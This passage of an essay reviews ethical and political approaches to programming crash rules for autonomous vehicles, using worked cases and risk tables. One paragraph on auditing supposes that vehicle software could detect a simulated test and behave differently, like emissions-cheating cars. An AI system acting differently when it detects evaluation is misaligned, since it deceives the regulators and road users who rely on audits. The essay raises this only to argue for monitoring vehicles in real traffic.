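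Every possible pair of answers to WALL and PAVEMENT appears in the table. In PAVEMENT, harm minimisation favours swerving because it reduces the expected deaths, and leximin favours it because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.3. The stay-in-lane rule and both readings of "uninvolved" forbid swerving because it puts a bystander in danger. In EQUAL, harm minimisation and leximin both rate the options equally, and a vehicle has a reason to brake only if its present course matters in itself.

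### Which assumption selects which rule?

If people care only about surviving, know all the odds, and have an equal chance of being anyone in the crash, they will choose harm minimisation. Each later row of the next table changes at least one of these assumptions.

| What changes | WALL | PAVEMENT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swerve | Swerve |
| They don't know how many people are in each position | Brake | Swerve |
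| They don't know any odds, even of surviving | No preference | No preference |
| They give extra weight to low chances of survival | Brake | Swerve |
| They choose a policy that protects whoever faces the highest lifetime risk | Depends on how many people ride | Swerve |
| Only passengers take part | Brake | No preference |
| They also want a pavement free of cars | Swerve | Brake |

The second row isolates one part of Leben's theory. He hides the number of people in each position and also has the parties follow maximin, but hiding the numbers is enough to change the answer in WALL. A person who knows only that they will be either the passenger or a pedestrian might treat the two as equally likely. Their chance of survival is then

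Brake: (0.99 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.52

Swerve: (0.01 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.50

This person doesn't have to be especially cautious to prefer braking. In PAVEMENT, the same method gives 0.6 for braking and 0.65 for swerving, so the method agrees with leximin in both cases. Much of the dispute between Harsanyi and Leben in these cases is therefore about whether the parties may count the pedestrians.

If the parties also don't know the odds of survival, they have no reason to prefer one manoeuvre over another, and the equal lottery is as good as any other choice. Taking away information can therefore move people from harm minimisation to leximin's answers and then to the lottery, without changing their values.

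Attitudes to risk make no difference to someone who simply wants the best overall chance of living. They do matter to someone who thinks a very low chance of survival is especially bad. Suppose this person gives a chance of survival *s* a cost of 1/*s*, so that 0.99 costs about 1, 0.05 costs 20 and 0.01 costs 100. The total costs in WALL are

Brake: 4 × 20 + 1 = 81

Swerve: 4 × 1 + 100 = 104

The person would brake for four pedestrians but swerve for six, when the totals would be 121 and 106. Leximin would require braking however many pedestrians there were. The formula is only an illustration, and a person who gave less extra weight to low chances might swerve for four.

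People choosing a policy instead of a single manoeuvre can compare lifetime risks. In the earlier city of a million people, there are ten crashes like WALL and ten like PAVEMENT over a lifetime. Half the residents ride in autonomous vehicles and a fifth are cyclists, none of whom ride in the vehicles. If vehicles apply leximin to each crash, they brake in WALL and swerve in PAVEMENT, and the highest lifetime risk is 83 in a million, for people who don't ride. If vehicles minimise harm by swerving in both cases, the highest risk is 27 in a million, for riders. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off resident should therefore choose harm minimisation. But if only a tenth of the residents ride, swerving in both cases gives each rider a risk of 106 in a million, while applying leximin to each crash keeps everyone's risk below 50 in a million. Someone with the same aim should then choose braking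 in WALL.

The rules also depend on who negotiates them. If car companies negotiate only with their customers, the vehicle will brake in WALL, and none of the negotiators will have a stake in PAVEMENT. Including pedestrians can change the choice in WALL. Including everyone who might be involved in PAVEMENT doesn't help the bystander, because someone with an equal chance of being any person there is twice as likely to be a cyclist as the bystander.

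Whatever the odds, the parties brake in PAVEMENT only if they leave out the cyclists, want something besides survival, or begin with a right that protects the bystander. So people who disagree about WALL may be disagreeing about what the parties should know, while people who disagree about PAVEMENT probably disagree about whether survival is all that counts. Identifying the assumption doesn't settle the argument, however, since anyone who dislikes the result can reject the assumption.

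### Starting from what everyone accepts

*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) takes up a problem from Rawls's later work. People in a free society hold different religions and moral theories, many of them reasonable. Rawls called this reasonable pluralism and concluded that the state should not base its fundamental rules on any single religion or moral theory. It should rely on public reason, which means justifying the rules with ideas that all reasonable citizens can share. Rawls used the term overlapping consensus for cases where citizens' different doctrines support the same political ideas.

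Himmelreich had treated crash rules as a question of what a society can agree to, and Keeling had replied that people can agree to something immoral. Brändle and Schmidt want a position between these two. They think the justification should be moral, but should use only moral commitments that citizens already share. They propose four steps:

1. Find out which relevant commitments all reasonable citizens share, using philosophy and social research.
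2. Try to fit them together. For example, a right to mobility may conflict with the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
3. Resolve the conflicts in different ways, treating no commitment as immune to revision, to produce several rival systems.
4. Adopt the most plausible system, and reopen the question if new experience or arguments call for it.

The result is a "full reflective equilibrium". Rawls's original position is optional in this procedure. Whether citizens accept the original position as a fair way to choose rules is an empirical question, and if they don't, Leben's argument can't justify a law to them.

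If citizens have a good deal in common, Brändle and Schmidt think they might agree on a fairly specific rule, such as that a vehicle must keep its initial direction unless it can significantly reduce the risk to the least advantaged party. In WALL and EQUAL, the vehicle would stay on course. In PAVEMENT, swerving reduces the highest risk of death from 0.8 to 0.7, so what the vehicle should do depends on whether a reduction of 0.1 is significant. The rule avoids leximin's sensitivity to tiny differences, but it fails in the case of the child and mother. Someone is certain to die whichever way the vehicle goes, so swerving can't reduce the risk to the worst-off person. Read literally, the rule makes the vehicle stay on course and kill both.

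If citizens agree on very little, the vehicle could follow roughly the rules that courts and legislators apply to human drivers. Brändle and Schmidt regard this as a stopgap, because traffic law contains ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that engineers can't easily turn into software, and because machines might be able to follow better rules than people can. Citizens might also have grounds to forbid the vehicles altogether. They might not agree on what counts as an adequate human driver, or any automated choice between victims might violate a shared duty not to treat people as objects. Brändle and Schmidt doubt that a society would stop the technology, and suggest that if it doesn't, it should at least try to shape how the technology develops.

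They give two reasons for seeking a rule that fits citizens' own sense of justice. First, citizens who accept a rule on those grounds have no reason to overturn it when political power shifts, whereas a bare compromise may not last. Carmakers need that stability too. Second, people are politically free only if they can see the law as one they might have made themselves.

The main difficulty comes at the fourth step. Most people probably accept both that more lives matter more than fewer and that a car should not drive at someone on the pavement. In PAVEMENT, they have to choose between these commitments. A utilitarian and a Kantian may share both and still disagree about which system is more plausible. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that citizens can give different weights to the commitments they share, and they call for more empirical research, which can measure these differences but can't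 determine whose weights the law should use.

### Combining surveys with moral theories

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose starting with public attitudes and then testing them against moral theories. First, researchers collect people's preferences and screen out those that depend on prejudice, passing moods or the wording of a question. They also check whether people behave as they say they would. Some experiments with virtual reality or real animals, for instance, suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than they say they are when asked hypothetical questions. Citizens' juries can then discuss the results. Finally, a smaller group that includes policymakers and experts compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A policy gains support when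 the public favours it and several theories agree.

Brändle and Schmidt revise the theories until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues instead look for a justified policy and expect philosophers to go on disagreeing. They give more weight to theories that philosophers take seriously than to merely popular principles, because a popular principle can be harmful.

They apply the method to the Moral Machine's results, using utilitarianism, a Kantian approach and a contractualism based on the veil of ignorance. None of the three supports sparing women over men, so the vehicle should ignore sex no matter how many people prefer otherwise. Utilitarians, contractualists and most of the public want to save the larger group, so the number of people should count. Age and disability need more study, but perhaps large differences should count and small ones should not. For example, it might be acceptable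 to save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, while a choice between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old might call for a coin toss. The German and EU rules already forbid weighting lives by such characteristics.

This method would make the vehicle swerve in WALL, but that result depends on which version of contractualism is used. Savulescu and colleagues assume, as Harsanyi did, that people behind the veil would choose whatever gives them the best chance of survival. With Leben's version instead, contractualism would favour braking. If the German commission's Kantian concern for uninvolved people covers the passenger, it would also favour braking, and two of the three theories would then oppose the swerve. Counting theories is unreliable when a philosopher can change the result by choosing a different version of the same theory.

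The public's preference for saving more people would still count in favour of swerving, but Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set procedure for cases where only some theories support a popular view. Hölzer makes a related criticism of how Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use the method. He thinks they risk merely adding public support to theoretical support, without explaining how to balance the two.

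Paulo and Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker. Their example is age, on which the surveys and the moral theories are both divided. They conclude from the right to non-discrimination that the rules should ignore age. This is a sensible way to resolve that disagreement, but Hölzer points out that several policies may be compatible with human rights. In PAVEMENT, the cyclists and the bystander all have a right to life, and neither braking nor swerving discriminates between them on personal grounds.

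### Making it a political question

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue that legislators should stop looking for the morally correct crash rule. They distinguish moral questions, about what "I" should do about other people's interests, from political questions, about what "we" should do to achieve our ends with the means we have. A driver whose brakes fail may face a moral question, but a car isn't a moral agent, and the person who writes its rules is making policy for a community. They call this view political minimalism because it doesn't prescribe any end, such as freedom or order, for every community.

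A legislature would first establish its community's general ends and their ranking, then choose the crash rule that best serves them. Citizens' moral opinions would be relevant facts but would not directly decide the rule. They matter because a law that offends them may fail, and because a community may want to preserve its moral convictions. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues prefer consensus conferences, in which citizens and experts discuss the public good, to surveys that ask people whom they would kill.

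Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest that a community that wants traffic policy to save as many lives as possible could give pedestrians priority in most circumstances, because they are more vulnerable. Like Héder, they point out that people switch between walking and riding, so they don't think this favours one part of society. Under this rule, the vehicle would swerve in WALL, perhaps even for a single pedestrian. In PAVEMENT, everyone at risk is outside the vehicle, so the rule would settle the case only if the legislature ranked pedestrians above cyclists. A community that put individual freedom above safety might choose different rules. Within one territory, though, Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues want all vehicles to follow the same rules, so that neither buyers nor manufacturers can choose their own.

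That proposal is practical and would remove the incentive to sell cars that put their occupants first. But it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to discover and rank a community's ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say this is mainly an empirical matter, which their philosophy doesn't address. People who want to save lives, respect bystanders and share risk fairly may all be describing real ends of their community, but they still have to decide which end takes priority when a car is about to hit two cyclists.

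Judging a policy only by how well it serves the community's ends is also risky. If most residents of a city drive and rank convenience above pedestrians' safety, a rule that protects drivers could count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow anyone to criticise such a rule morally, but they think the political perspective should usually take precedence when a society regulates these vehicles. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that this approach can't properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate political authority. A pedestrian with no influence over the community's priorities would have good reason to share that suspicion.

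*Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) is mainly about legitimacy. Its example is a left turn across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but a large fleet will make so many that some people will get hurt. The fleet could avoid these turns by driving round the block, which would take longer. A moral theory might give an answer and a survey might show what people prefer, but neither settles who has the authority to impose the answer on everyone.

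Himmelreich compares this with eating meat. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, they could still think that the state should leave people free to do it, or that a private company had no right to regulate it. He therefore wants designers to respect reasonable disagreement, leave people some freedom to act on their own judgment, and ask which institution should be allowed to decide. Companies could open decisions about basic goods such as safety to government regulation, input from stakeholders or public deliberation. Passengers might also control some driving settings.

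Himmelreich's approach gives a reason to object if a robotaxi company decides by itself that its cars will swerve in PAVEMENT, even if swerving is the right rule. It doesn't recommend a manoeuvre in any of the three cases. Letting passengers decide is more plausible for left turns than for crashes, because a passenger who chooses the longer route mostly gives up their own time, while one who tells the car never to hit a wall transfers the danger to pedestrians. Himmelreich also thinks people should sometimes be free to put their own interests first to some extent. That could support a modest preference for the passenger, though how modest would matter to the pedestrians.

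His approach can rule out decision-makers more easily than decisions. Two countries' parliaments could follow equally good procedures and pass opposite laws about PAVEMENT, and a car would then have to change its behaviour when it crossed the border. This may be acceptable, since countries already have different speed limits. But if the bystander has a right not to have a car steered at them, a well-run vote can't take that right away.

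### Letting an algorithm combine the answers

Rahwan's proposal for an algorithmic social contract comes closest to a procedure a computer could carry out. People first express their values through surveys, public debate or automated analysis of their online writing. Researchers measure how each design shifts risk between groups. The groups then negotiate the trade-offs, and auditors check that the vehicles follow the agreed rules.

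For the negotiation, Rahwan suggests either a contract theory, with Leben's algorithm as the example, or computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The second option raises the philosophical dispute again when someone has to pick the method for combining preferences.

Suppose 10% of the people in the imaginary city ride in autonomous vehicles, 20% cycle, and the other 70% do neither. Each person wants only to reduce their own lifetime risk. The table shows the outcome under three ways of combining their interests, including the total deaths from the city's 20 crashes.

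| Method | WALL | PAVEMENT | Expected deaths | Highest lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | Swerve | Brake | 26 | 99 in a million |
| Lowest total risk | Swerve | Swerve | 17 | 106 in a million |
| Lowest risk for the most exposed person | Brake | Swerve | 45 | 49 in a million |

Nine-tenths of the residents don't ride, so a majority votes to swerve in WALL. Four-fifths don't cycle, so a different majority votes to brake in PAVEMENT. Majority voting thus gives the same answers as the claims reading of "uninvolved", although nobody in the city has considered anyone's claims. Adding up the risks leads to harm minimisation, and protecting the most exposed person leads to leximin's answers. The facts and the preferences are the same in every row, so the city's choice of aggregation method largely determines its crash rule.

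A vote also gives each resident the same influence, however much they have at stake. In PAVEMENT, the non-cyclists win the vote although each cyclist has about ten times as much at stake. Residents could limit this by agreeing beforehand on rights that no vote may override, but they would then need a way other than voting to choose those rights.

Rahwan's ideas about compliance are useful whichever procedure a society adopts. He wants auditors to judge a vehicle by its behaviour rather than its source code, because its behaviour also depends on the data it learned from. An auditor could run it through simulated traffic to see whether it puts too much risk on pedestrians or cyclists. But the vehicle's software might detect the test, perhaps because the simulation contains so many dilemmas, and behave differently, as some cars' software did during emissions tests. Auditors would therefore also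 have to watch the vehicles in real traffic. Unavoidable collisions are rare, so they might wait years for enough crashes to tell whether a fleet follows the agreed rule.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Once people have agreed on a rule through any of these procedures, someone still has to translate it into terms a vehicle can use. In a 2025 paper that Hölzer discusses, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argued that regulation of automated vehicles has to "speak to code, not to humans". Legislators write in abstract terms for readers who can interpret them, whereas a vehicle compares probabilities, distances and times. Sütfeld and colleagues think the translation leaves so much room for interpretation that the present rules hardly constrain what a vehicle does. If regulators don't translate the rules, manufacturers have to, and Sütfeld and colleagues object to leaving ethical decisions about public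 safety to private companies. Thorough testing also requires a precise definition of acceptable behaviour, which Hölzer notes nobody has yet produced.

Taking a general rule literally can give absurd results. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) considers a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which an automated vehicle may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. Such a vehicle could not brake suddenly even to avoid a collision, because its passengers might get whiplash.

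A subtler problem with Brändle and Schmidt's sample rule is that a programmer must decide what "significantly" means. In PAVEMENT, the vehicle drives onto the pavement if the programmer sets the threshold at a 0.05 reduction in risk, but brakes into the cyclists if the threshold is 0.2. A parliament could therefore pass the rule unanimously but leave the programmer to decide its most controversial application.

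Precise wording can make a rule harder to agree on, though. People who want to protect bystanders and people who want to save the most lives can both vote for a rule that says "significantly", each expecting the word to mean what they prefer. Once the bill contains a number, one side can see that it has lost. The overlapping consensus may therefore be widest when the rule is too vague to program. A legislature could reduce the problem by publishing the results of a proposed threshold in a set of test cases, so that people could object to them before voting.

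Reed and colleagues think new traffic rules made specifically for autonomous vehicles would be inappropriate. They prefer ethical goal functions, but somebody would still have to choose the weights in those functions.

Manufacturers currently make much of that choice. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in both the German act and the EU's 2022 regulation. Both ban weighting by personal characteristics but otherwise leave much open about how to choose between manoeuvres. An engineer may have to decide how likely a collision must be before the vehicle leaves its lane, or how much a passenger's injury counts in a cost function.

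Approval authorities can reject a vehicle that fails their tests, and courts can hold a company liable after a crash, but neither will necessarily see the threshold or the weights. A regulator could require the company to submit its vehicle's response to the PAVEMENT case, along with the numbers used to produce it, before the vehicle goes on the road.
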